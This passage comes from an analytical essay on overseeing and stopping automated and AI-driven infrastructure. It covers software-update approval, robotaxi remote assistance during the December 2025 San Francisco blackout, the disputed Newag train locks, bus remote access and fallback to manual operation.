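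The regulation governs the process but doesn't specify how much test driving a new version needs. The carmaker is also the first to judge whether an update matters. A change to how a driverless car predicts other road users would presumably have qualified, so an authority would have seen the August 2025 release before it reached public roads. The authority probably would not have found the school-bus fault, since the company's own engineers had missed it.

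In the United States, by contrast, makers certify their own vehicles, and no federal body approves a version in advance. Legal duties begin once there is a defect. According to a letter from NHTSA, a maker that has notified the regulator may not sell the affected equipment until it has applied the remedy, and it must file eight quarterly progress reports. These duties make sense for a million privately owned cars, whose owners have to hear about the defect and act on it, but they do less when one company owns every car. Waymo filed the school-bus recall on 10 December 2025, more than three weeks after it had repaired the last car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes an earlier Waymo recall, which reached the regulator in May 2025 and covered only software older than a November 2024 release.

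Such a recall creates a public record, which lets the regulator later ask whether the remedy worked, as NHTSA did over the school buses. But a recall does little to slow down a bad update. In November 2026, California, rather than NHTSA, took the cars off the freeways by acting through their operating permits.

Railways generally require evidence before a change. Under the EU's common safety method, the company proposing a change judges whether it is significant, based on factors such as how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether it can be reversed. If it is significant, an independent body must check the risk assessment. For signalling software, engineers must also work out which functions the change could affect and test or prove them again. This process suits an interlocking, whose rules may stay the same for ten years. A dispatching model retrained every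 month would probably be waiting for approval most of the time, unless the interlocking beneath it made most of its errors harmless.

At sea much of this work falls to classification societies, private bodies that set technical rules for ships and inspect them. Their common rules sort a ship's computer systems into three categories by what a failure could cause. For the more dangerous categories, suppliers and owners need a documented procedure for changing software and a record of the installed versions, and the society may want to review or witness tests of a significant change. The rules are designed for occasional changes. A crew in mid-ocean also cannot call out a technician if an update to the steering system goes wrong, so it is usually safer to wait until the ship is in port.

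### Why trains run with known flaws

Slow approval of updates keeps evidence from earlier tests valid, but it also leaves faults in service for longer. If a researcher reports a security hole in a metro line's signalling software and the supplier has a patch ready, the metro may still have to run for weeks or months without it, whereas an office would install such a patch that evening.

Part of the delay comes from the safety rules, because a security patch to safety equipment changes that equipment. Until engineers have shown that the patch leaves the signalling logic intact, installing it could create a worse danger than the vulnerability it fixes. Much of the remaining delay comes from the short time available for work each night. Suppose the line closes from 00:30 to 05:00, and staff need 45 minutes to make the track safe and 75 minutes for tests before the first train. That leaves two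 and a half hours for updates. If each of 60 trackside cabinets takes 50 minutes and three teams work in parallel, they can update nine cabinets a night and need seven nights. During that week the line runs on two versions, so somebody must first show that the two work together. The teams must also reserve enough time each night to restore the old version if a test fails, which may extend the work to two weeks.

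In Help Net Security's *Where IT meets OT and railway cybersecurity gets harder*, Jorge Aldegunde, who heads railway services at the certification company DNV, describes how operators decide what to do about a security hole. They first ask whether anyone could exploit it, and how. Then they weigh the likelihood of an attack against the possible damage. If a patch exists, they try to fit it into planned maintenance. If none exists, they look for other protection, such as separating the affected equipment from other networks, watching it more closely, or restricting operations.

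Keeping the trains running is often the right decision. If the line closes, many passengers will travel by car, which is far more dangerous per mile, and an intruder may only be able to use the security hole from inside a locked equipment room. But if the flaw could make a signal show clear when it shouldn't, even without an intruder, the operator should stop the trains or run them slowly under manual instructions, regardless of the timetable.

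The weighing becomes harder when several companies share the equipment. Aldegunde says the real difficulty is where components and systems from different parties join, and that responsibility rarely rests with one party. The supplier may know how serious the flaw is but not how the line operates. The operator knows the line but may have no right to inspect the code, and the maintenance contractor controls the overnight maintenance periods. Any of the three can delay the patch, and each may give passengers a different reason why the train is running with a known flaw.

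## Human supervision of many machines

An operator that keeps running equipment with a known flaw often has staff watch it more closely. This helps only if the staff can notice trouble, judge it and correct it in time. The fourth premise is that the people who supervise distributed AI can't do this. Evidence from the remote assistants of driverless cars is mixed. On an ordinary day, they seem to answer a car within seconds. But when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, they couldn't keep up, and stationary cars delayed an ambulance and fire crews.

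### Approving, watching and answering

Some supervisors approve each action before the machine takes it, as São Paulo's engineers do with Google's suggested signal timings. Their work grows with the number of actions, so one engineer can approve a few timing changes a day, but nobody could approve each use of a car's brakes.

Other supervisors watch a machine that acts by itself and step in if something looks wrong. Control-room staff on a driverless metro do this, as does the test driver in a prototype car. Their work grows with the number of machines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. If those assistants had to watch the cars, and each could check one car per second, every car would be checked once every 43 seconds. At 30 mph, a car would travel more than a third of a mile between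 checks.

Waymo's assistants therefore respond only when a car requests help, instead of watching the fleet. Since most cars need no help at any given moment, a few people can serve many cars. The weakness is that a car has to detect that it needs help. The Waymo car that rolled past a hidden police officer, for example, presumably detected nothing that would have triggered a request.

### Bainbridge's ironies

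In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the basic difficulty of supervising automated systems, using industrial processes such as chemical plants and steelworks. She argued that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. She complained that this may be an arbitrary collection of tasks for which nobody has planned any support (reproduced on the aviation site Inner Airmanship, 2018).

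The operator also gets worse at those tasks. Operators learn how a process responds by controlling it all day, and they gradually forget when they only monitor it. When a formerly skilled operator takes over, they may correct too much or too late and make the process swing back and forth, as drivers do in a stop-and-go wave. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running.

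Monitoring is a strange job to give a person. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, a 2025 paper on AI-assisted design, summarises Bainbridge's point that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than people, and then ask people to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

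Bainbridge's paper makes an argument about industrial plants and doesn't show how often supervisors fail. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating human variability as a defect, and argues that few of the usual remedies would work if people did not adapt and improvise. San Francisco's mayor improvised when he got around a jammed hotline by contacting Waymo's chief executive himself.

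### Automation bias

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes automation bias as using an automated recommendation in place of vigilant reasoning. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in 1999 with a simulated flight task. People without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of the events they had to catch. People with a very reliable aid caught only 59% of the events that it failed to point out. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though other instruments that they knew were reliable showed it was wrong. The participants were students, but professional pilots made the same kinds of mistake in a related experiment.

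One remedy for overreliance is to make people commit to a decision before they see the machine's. In a 2021 experiment cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, this reduced overreliance, but people trusted and preferred designs without this step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls such obstacles "strategic friction" and also recommends measuring how well supervisors perform. Counting their approvals would not be enough because, as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out, a person can keep reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention. A recruiter may come to follow biased advice in the same way.

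### Taking over

A person who has noticed the problem still needs time to act. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control at 70 mph, with no emergency and no deadline. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and the slowest would have covered half a mile in that time. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, so a driver can have their hands on the wheel well before they have proper control of the car.

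A human supervisor can stop paying attention even with only one machine to watch. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The woman in the driver's seat was looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent it.

Robotaxi companies mostly have the car stop first so that nobody has to take over at speed, though the stopped car may block traffic. In letters to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Tesla wrote that its remote operators can drive a car as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo wrote that it has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but that it had never used the tool outside training.

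Ships usually allow more time. The European research project MUNIN, which ended in 2015, planned for one person ashore to monitor six crewless ships. With 20 minutes before a possible collision, that person could be slow to respond and still have time to act. But someone ashore can't feel a ship roll or vibrate, and so would lack some of the information a captain uses.

### A question from a school-bus stop

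Waymo described its remote assistance in its letter to the senator. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which the system assigns to a free assistant with the right certificate. The assistant supplies a fact or suggests a path, which the car may use or reject. The car usually resolves the question before anyone answers. When an assistant answers, the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

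The letter also describes training that addresses some of Bainbridge's concerns. Assistants practise on recordings of real events and must requalify every six months, and supervisors check samples of their work. But Waymo grades them on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them a reason to answer quickly.

Accuracy mattered more than speed on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to check whether it was a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB, another car then passed the bus, and a remote assistant in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, so drivers at the scene also got it wrong. But the Waymo was right to stop and check, and it drove on after a person gave it the wrong answer.

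*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on replies from seven companies, uses this case to question the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It asks whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the picture. Distance is an unlikely explanation, because this assistant was not in the Philippines, where about half of Waymo's assistants are. The report's stronger complaints are that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help and that no federal standards cover remote assistance.

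The office also worries about transmission delays, which averaged about 100 to 300 milliseconds one way. Such a delay matters a great deal to somebody steering a moving car remotely. When a stationary car only needs the answer to a yes-or-no question, the delay matters much less than the wait for an available assistant.

### The San Francisco blackout

Fortune (2025) reported that on 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation of the electricity company PG&E cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the company's customers there. Traffic lights went dark and could not switch to flashing red, their usual fallback, because that also needs electricity.

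Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a human assistant and waits for the answer before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced this check as a precaution in the early days of its service. The check had worked in smaller outages.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm Waymo began calling some of them back because its own depots were losing power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume. It was close to sunset, which may have made junctions harder to judge, although Waymo doesn't offer this explanation. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions while traffic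 built up around them. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service and started getting the cars parked or back to their depots.

By then the city was having trouble reaching the company. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one employee was on the line for 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, found that at least three cars had directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes. Cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

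Waymo later acknowledged that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its hotline. So the people who were supposed to clear the road could not easily tell the company which cars to move first. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually asked the company's leadership directly to take the cars off the streets. Waymo gave a different reason for the timing, saying that it had wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic.

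Service resumed the next day. Waymo then changed its software so that it can mark a region as blacked out, which lets cars there cross dark junctions without sending a request to staff. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. Either measure could have helped on 20 December, when nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the pause in service.

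### What the numbers count

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the company's critics cite nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more and about 60 cars that people had to move by hand. These figures became public through a Fast Company investigation and a city hearing on 2 March 2026. Wilkins (2026), *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows*, and GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* both summarise the investigation. Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports on the hearing.

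Both sources for the count of stops rely on Waymo's own data, which officials cited at the hearing, so having two sources does not make the count more certain. Waymo first treated the number as confidential, then disclosed in its January filing that there were 1,593 stops between noon and 11 pm. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. That leaves fewer than 64 for people to handle, which is consistent with SFCTA's figure of at least 63.

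SFCTA also mistakenly reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Only 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. The count also includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or other people's driving, so not every stop happened at a dark signal.

None of these figures measures the harm done to traffic. A car that blocked a junction for forty minutes counts as one stop, the same as a car that blocked it for two. The 7,000 crossings likewise presumably include any car that waited a quarter of an hour for permission before going. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to disclose how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

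### How the queue grows

Waymo also doesn't publish how many requests arrive or how long each takes, so this example uses invented rates. If 70 assistants each clear one request a minute and 100 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and at 70 a minute a new one waits almost nine minutes.

Stalled cars make this worse because they create further requests. A robotaxi stuck behind another robotaxi may send a request too. The last two columns of the table assume that each waiting car causes one extra request every 20 minutes.

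| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request (minutes) | Waiting, with extra requests | Wait, with extra requests (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 2.1 | 170 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 300 | 4.3 | 389 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 600 | 8.6 | 1,031 | 14.7 |

The difference matters most when the surge ends. If ordinary requests drop to 50 a minute after 20 minutes, the backlog of 600 shrinks by 20 a minute and is gone in half an hour. The backlog of 1,031 keeps growing because the waiting cars generate about 52 extra requests a minute, bringing the total to 102, and the assistants can clear only 70. It would have cleared by itself only if the surge had ended within about the first ten minutes, while fewer than 400 cars were waiting. After that, the company has to take cars off the road or find more staff.

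A real backlog would level off sooner, because a fleet has a limited number of cars and some of them resolve their own requests. Still, the calculation shows why a company might not anticipate the problem. If requests arrive at random at an average of 60 a minute, 70 assistants keep the average wait below one second, so the company could not tell from those waits that a backlog would form at 100 a minute.

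### Smith's explanations

Before Waymo explained itself, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, suggested several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The blackout might have cut the wireless links, so the cars could not receive help. Or the assistants might have been able to reach the cars, but the cars rejected every recommendation. Smith also suspected poor systems for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests when there are more than the staff can handle. Such systems could cause much longer delays than the shortage of staff alone.

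Waymo's account supports the explanation that capacity was too low. It doesn't settle whether poor sorting of requests added to the delays, although the company told the hearing that it had since introduced a kind of triage for operational problems. The account doesn't mention a loss of communications, and a large loss seems unlikely because so many requests reached the assistants.

Smith observed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If five are lined up in a narrow street and the front car's request for help arrives last, a system that answers requests in order of arrival will clear the four cars behind it first, though they cannot move. Answering the front car first would free all five. Assistants could only do this if their software showed them the line of cars as one problem, which Smith thinks is difficult when a company treats each car as independent. A street can therefore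 stay blocked even when a company has enough assistants and they all answer correctly.

### Would better software need fewer people?

In response to worries about staffing, Waymo says its cars have made fewer requests for help per mile as the software has improved, and it expects staffing to "change accordingly". It sets staffing using forecasts for each city and time of day. This works for predictable demand, such as on Friday evenings, but a forecast based on ordinary traffic will not predict the requests caused by a substation fire.

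Better software can lower the peak number of requests as well as the average when engineers have already studied the cause. Cars with information about a blackout do not request a human check at each dark signal, so a repeat of 20 December should produce far fewer requests. However, the cars now cross those junctions without that check. One person's decision to mark a region as blacked out also affects every car in it, so a mistake could send hundreds of cars through junctions where they should have requested a check.

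The cars have since stopped for other reasons. Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, some ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, flooded streets led to the pause that Campbell reported. These cases show that many cars can still get stuck on the same day, even with the response to dark signals fixed. Neither report shows that the assistants were overloaded again, so the cases don't prove that the queue is still a problem.

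Better software could even lengthen the wait when an unforeseen problem causes a surge in requests. In another invented case, improvements cut ordinary requests from 50 a minute to 10, and the company cuts its assistants in proportion, from 70 to 14. Then a new problem produces 100 requests a minute. After 20 minutes, 1,720 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than two hours, compared with nine minutes if the company had kept all 70 assistants. The wait would stay at nine minutes only if the improvements had also reduced the surge to 20 requests a minute. They might have, because a more capable car may also cope better with strange situations, but nobody can confirm that from its performance on ordinary days.

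Bainbridge had reached a similar conclusion about factories, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human operator, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In the same article, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that after a failed response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

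An earthquake would be a harder test because it could damage roads, power lines and mobile networks at once. The assistants would face many kinds of question that no single regional setting could resolve. Waymo told the March hearing that it had strengthened its ability to bring in extra staff during a crisis. According to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), the company did not say how many people it could add, so outsiders cannot calculate how large a surge it could now handle.

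## Who can stop an installed system, and when stopping is safe

When supervisors can't keep up with a fleet, they can still stop it, as Waymo did on the evening of the San Francisco blackout. The fifth premise is that operators cannot easily stop distributed AI or replace it. Whether they can depends on who has the technical power to stop a machine, what happens around it once it stops, and how long its owner can manage without it. A train can stop safely almost anywhere, but a region can't do without its trains for long, while a city can do without robotaxis quite easily, even though stopping one mid-trip may be dangerous.

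### Trains that would not start

A machine's owner does not always decide whether it runs. In 2017 the Polish manufacturer Newag delivered 11 Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway. Four years later the railway hired SPS, an independent workshop, to overhaul them, choosing it over Newag and a third bidder. Each overhaul was due to take about three months. Seven months after signing the contract, SPS had still not got the trains running, according to the chronology in Newag's white paper on the dispute, *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025).

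SPS asked members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to find out why. The researchers, MrTick, q3k and Redford, say in their talk *Breaking "DRM" in Polish trains* that all the trains became unable to move a few days after arriving at the workshop. Woźniak's *Newag admits* describes what they found in the control software, which was ordinary code without AI. One condition locked a train if it had stood still for more than 21 days, which is normal during an overhaul but rare in service. Other trains locked when they were inside certain areas, which included independent workshops. One train locked itself every year on 21 November and 21 December and unlocked on the first of the following month. An independent workshop had planned to service that train in November 2021.

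The researchers concluded that the locks were deliberate, and Poland's computer emergency response team considered their analysis trustworthy. A director of another railway, Koleje Mazowieckie, told a parliamentary meeting that, of its 23 types of vehicle, his company had encountered the problem only with these trains.

Newag denies that it introduced anything to make trains fail or to keep competitors from servicing them. It says it has no motive, because maintenance is only about 5% of its business. It also says SPS could not start the trains because neither SPS nor the railway had a licence for the control software. Newag has also suggested that competitors tampered with the software. But as Woźniak points out, Newag states in its own lawsuit that the researchers installed no modified software, so it is hard to see how they could have added the locks.

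The courts have not yet settled the dispute. Newag is suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector in two cities. It is seeking more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw, over copyright and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly over damage to its reputation, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). The competition office has opened an inquiry into Newag's practices. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau began auditing a contract for 17 Newag trains in another region in March 2024, according to its *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units*.

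The lawsuits were still under way in May 2026, when Newag was also asking parliament to lift the immunity of Paulina Matysiak, an MP who had spoken publicly about the trains. wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki* reports the company's statement that an outside expert it had commissioned found no such locks. An audit the manufacturer ordered is weaker evidence than one by a court's own expert would be, but the technical findings now conflict.

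If the researchers are right, the trains were stopped by locks already on board, triggered by a date, a place or a long enough pause, and not by anyone at a distance. Railway Technology quotes their statement that Impuls software cannot be updated remotely. A railway that checked only for remote connections would have missed the locks.

Finding the cause was not enough to remove it. The researchers got trains moving by changing stored settings rather than the program, because a modified program would have needed new certification before the trains could legally run. They therefore left the train with the date lock as it was.

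### Ruter's test of two buses

In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo region, tested two buses for remote access at an isolated site in the mountains: a new one from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter found that Yutong had direct digital access to each bus for updates and diagnostics (Fortune, 2025). This access extended to the battery and power management, so Yutong could in theory disable a bus (electrive, *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?*, 2025). The VDL bus had no such connection, but it also couldn't receive wireless updates. The cameras on the buses were not connected to the internet (EMTA, *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo*).

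electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) reports Yutong's answer that no software system could manipulate the steering, brakes or acceleration. This doesn't fully answer Ruter's point, because a bus that loses battery power will stop without anyone touching its brakes. Yutong's more relevant claim, in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, is that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but no vehicle controls. These limits are more reassuring if the bus itself enforces them than if the company merely promises to keep them.

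Ruter demonstrated access but described misuse only as a possibility. It also noted that the connection was poorly concealed, which one wouldn't expect of a secret switch. In Poland, everybody agrees that the trains would not start, but the parties dispute why. Neither case shows a maker remotely stopping a public vehicle against its owner's wishes.

Remote locking does work on other machines. In 2022, Russian soldiers reportedly took tractors and harvesters from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol, but found that someone had locked them remotely, in this case to the rightful owner's benefit.

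Access also matters when nobody intends harm, because a faulty update could disable the same buses as a hostile one. Ruter found that a Yutong bus has a single access point to its critical functions, so an operator can easily isolate the bus. Someone then has to install each update by hand. If that takes an hour per bus, one mechanic needs about seven and a half working weeks to update 300 buses.

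### What happens when a machine stops

Suppose the right person does have the power to stop a machine. The danger then depends mostly on where the machine is.

| What stops | What protects it | When the stop is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| A train held at a signal | Signals behind it keep other trains away | In a smoke-filled tunnel, or after hours without heating or power |
| A car halted in a live lane | Hazard lights and the attention of other drivers | On a fast road, or in the path of an ambulance |
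| A ship without propulsion in a narrow channel | Its anchor, and tugs if any are close | Almost immediately, because the ship keeps moving |
| A junction whose controller fails | Flashing red, if there is power, and drivers who take turns | In heavy traffic, or when the lights are dark at night |

Trains are the safest to stop because engineers designed the railway around stopping. A train's brakes come on if they lose air pressure, and the interlocking keeps the track behind it closed to other trains. A stopped train can still become dangerous if passengers leave it. In March 2018, ice on the electric rail stranded several trains near Lewisham in London, and after hours on board some passengers climbed down onto the tracks.

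Roads have no equivalent of railway interlocking to protect a stationary car. A driver at 60 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 90 metres to stop. On an empty, straight road, the driver can see the car from at least that far away, but a driver following a lorry may not see it until the lorry swerves, with 40 metres left.

A ship that loses propulsion keeps moving, and a large one may need a long way to slow down. At 8 knots, a ship covers about 250 metres a minute. If wind pushes a 40-metre-wide ship sideways at one knot from the middle of a 300-metre channel, the ship reaches the edge in a little over four minutes. The container ship *Dali* lost electrical power as it left Baltimore in March 2024 and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge about four minutes later, killing six road workers. Anyone who switches off a ship's automation therefore has to leave the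 engine and rudder working and have somebody ready to use them.

A failed junction becomes dangerous more slowly. Suppose a junction can handle 3,000 vehicles an hour with working signals, and 1,800 when the signals are off and drivers take turns. At night, when 300 vehicles arrive in an hour, few drivers will be delayed more than a moment. In a rush hour when 2,600 arrive, the queue grows by 800 vehicles, more than enough to block the neighbouring junctions.

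### What should count as a minimal risk condition

Engineers call the fallback state of a driverless car a minimal risk condition. SAE International, the engineering association that defined the levels of driving automation, describes it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Under this definition, the car may leave traffic or stop in its lane. California's 2018 rules used the term "low-risk operating condition" instead. A car that stops in the middle lane of a freeway can meet SAE's definition but not California's, because its risk of a crash is lower than if it kept driving without working sensors, but still not low.

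An example with invented numbers illustrates the choice between stopping and driving on. A car on a freeway loses a sensor shortly before an exit. If it stops in its lane, it waits 20 minutes for recovery, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit each minute, or about 1 in 500 in total. If it drives slowly to the exit, its chance of crashing on the way is 1 in 5,000, so driving on is ten times safer. On a quiet street, the chance of being hit might be one in a million per minute, or 1 in 50,000 over the same wait. If driving on still carries a 1 in 5,000 risk, stopping is ten times safer there.

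Makers have a good reason to want the wide definition, because a car that has lost its sensors or its computer may be unable to do anything but stop. If the rules demanded more, no design could comply in every failure. But the wide definition also lets a company count a stop as a success wherever it happens. Firefighters also object that the definition is based on crash risk, which may be very low for a robotaxi stopped in front of a fire engine.

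A rule that cars must always clear the lane would cause trouble too. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Staying put would have been far better, but the software would have had to detect that someone was under the car.

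### Stopping a whole fleet

A car in a fallback state still uses power, and its battery can run out. Popa reports that dozens of Waymo's cars stalled in gridlock after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026, and that crews had to tow several that had run out of charge. One resident said he sat in traffic for two hours. If a stationary robotaxi uses 3 kilowatts for its computers and air conditioning, it would use 6 kilowatt-hours in two hours, or about 7% of a 90 kilowatt-hour battery. A car that entered such a jam with 5% charge would run out, and the company could then no longer move it to the kerb remotely.

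The flood of 18 November went better, apparently because Waymo acted earlier. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, a register entry compiled from press reports, gives Waymo's account that it tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at around 11 am. The service was still paused at 3 pm. The entry lists two cars in trouble, one blocking a flooded junction and one disabled at another. That is far fewer than dozens, but a morning storm and a holiday crowd at night are too different for a fair comparison.

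A week earlier, California had barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after they drove into closed lanes, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. This was the easiest of the three stops technically, because Waymo could plan new trips on city streets and no car had to halt in a live lane. Cruise also stopped driverless service nationwide in 2023, two days after California suspended its permits.

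Regulators can therefore stop a fleet quickly once they decide to, but in November the decision itself was slow. The first car that autumn to enter a closed lane did so on 1 October or soon after, and regulators barred the fleet from motorways about six weeks later. The pause may also have increased the risk of crashes, because it moved trips to city streets, which generally have more crashes per mile than motorways.

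Passengers who lost their freeway rides could take a taxi, drive or accept a slower trip, so the fifth premise's claim about replacement is mostly false for robotaxis at their current scale. It would be closer to true in a city where the taxi industry had disappeared.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why societies tend to notice such dependence late. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

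The navigation app in the Braess example followed this pattern. While the app had few users, the city could easily have asked its maker to drop the shortcut, but it had no reason to. By the time the harm was obvious, every driver relied on the app.

Replacement costs can also make it hard for a city to remove learned traffic signals. Suppose a new controller costs $20,000 installed. Replacing the controllers in a 10-junction trial would cost $200,000, but 10 junctions are too few to show how the controllers affect one another across the city. Replacing all 1,000 would cost $20 million. If each lasts 15 years and the city replaces them only as they wear out, it will replace about 67 a year and take 15 years to finish. Ships commonly serve for 25 years or more and trains for 30 or more, so a railway that accepts unsuitable terms today may still be bound by them in the 2050s.

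Dependence on a single supplier often begins with the terms of the purchase contract. Newag argues that a railway may hand maintenance to another company only if the railway has secured the documentation, the software and a licence. It also says Poland's rail regulator had repeatedly told railways to settle this in their purchase contracts. Woźniak, who sides with the researchers on nearly everything else, wants public buyers to demand source code and the right to let third parties modify it. Both positions imply that buyers should settle these terms before signing, while several makers are still competing for the order.

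Collingridge himself made a similar recommendation, to choose technologies that remain cheap to correct even if they perform somewhat worse, because nobody can foresee all the harm. The dilemma therefore supports caution about particular purchases more strongly than it supports the prediction that control must be lost.

In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) take a more urgent view of American infrastructure. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would deepen reliance on AI and leave people fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course. They want safeguards now, before reversal becomes "difficult and prohibitively costly". They also point out that AI in turn depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A power company might need a remote model to restore its grid when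 the model itself depends on that grid for electricity, although data centres do have backup generators.

The study draws on a year of research and long experience with other digital technology, and it makes a fair comparison with utilities that went online in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. But its claims about reversal are predictions, and many organisations that suddenly lost their computers coped better than those predictions would suggest.

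### Going back to manual work

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware disabled the computers of Maersk, which then carried nearly a fifth of the world's container trade. Its chairman said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while staff handled about 80% of the usual volume by hand. They took bookings through private email and messaging apps and tracked containers on paper. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

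Ukrainian power companies had recovered even faster in December 2015, after intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. American air traffic controllers also managed with what still worked during the network failure of November 2026.

These cases show that an organisation can go back to manual work, but they all relied on people who already knew the work and equipment that still had manual controls, and future cases may not have either. At Maersk the computers mostly held records, while officers steered the ships and drivers worked many of the cranes. Maasvlakte II in Rotterdam, one of the company's most heavily automated terminals, stood still for days, because paper records are of little use when a crane has no cab for a driver.

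Knowledge of manual work disappears through ordinary staff turnover, without anyone deciding to give it up. If a tenth of a railway's dispatchers leave each year and their successors only ever learn to work with the AI, then after seven years fewer than half of the dispatchers will have worked without it, and after twenty years only about one in eight will have.

RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) describes how American states had to call programmers out of retirement early in the pandemic because their unemployment systems ran on COBOL, a language that introductory courses now rarely teach. The states were lucky that enough of these programmers were still available. RAND proposes a reserve of critical workers, with paid training places, written procedures, regular recertification and drills. It concedes that such a reserve looks unproductive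 until it is needed, and for that reason doubts that markets will provide one.

Mail & Guardian's *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026), an opinion article, distinguishes human override from operational fallback. Control room staff may be able to switch the AI off but unable to do the work without it, if nobody practises the task and the other sources of information have gone. The article suggests occasionally running the room with part of the AI unavailable, to learn which decisions become slower and which operations must stop. For a dispatcher who works 220 shifts a year, one such shift every quarter would be less than 2% of working time.

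A city that switches off SCOOT, the adaptive traffic signal system, can return to fixed timings, but the added delay can depend heavily on how current those timings are. Based on the UK transport department's estimates of what SCOOT saves, delay would rise by about 14% if the city had kept its fixed plans up to date, and by 25% if it had let them age as most cities do. Updating the fixed plans is therefore useful even while SCOOT is running, though the spending may be hard to justify.

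## Hiring and credit decisions made by shared models

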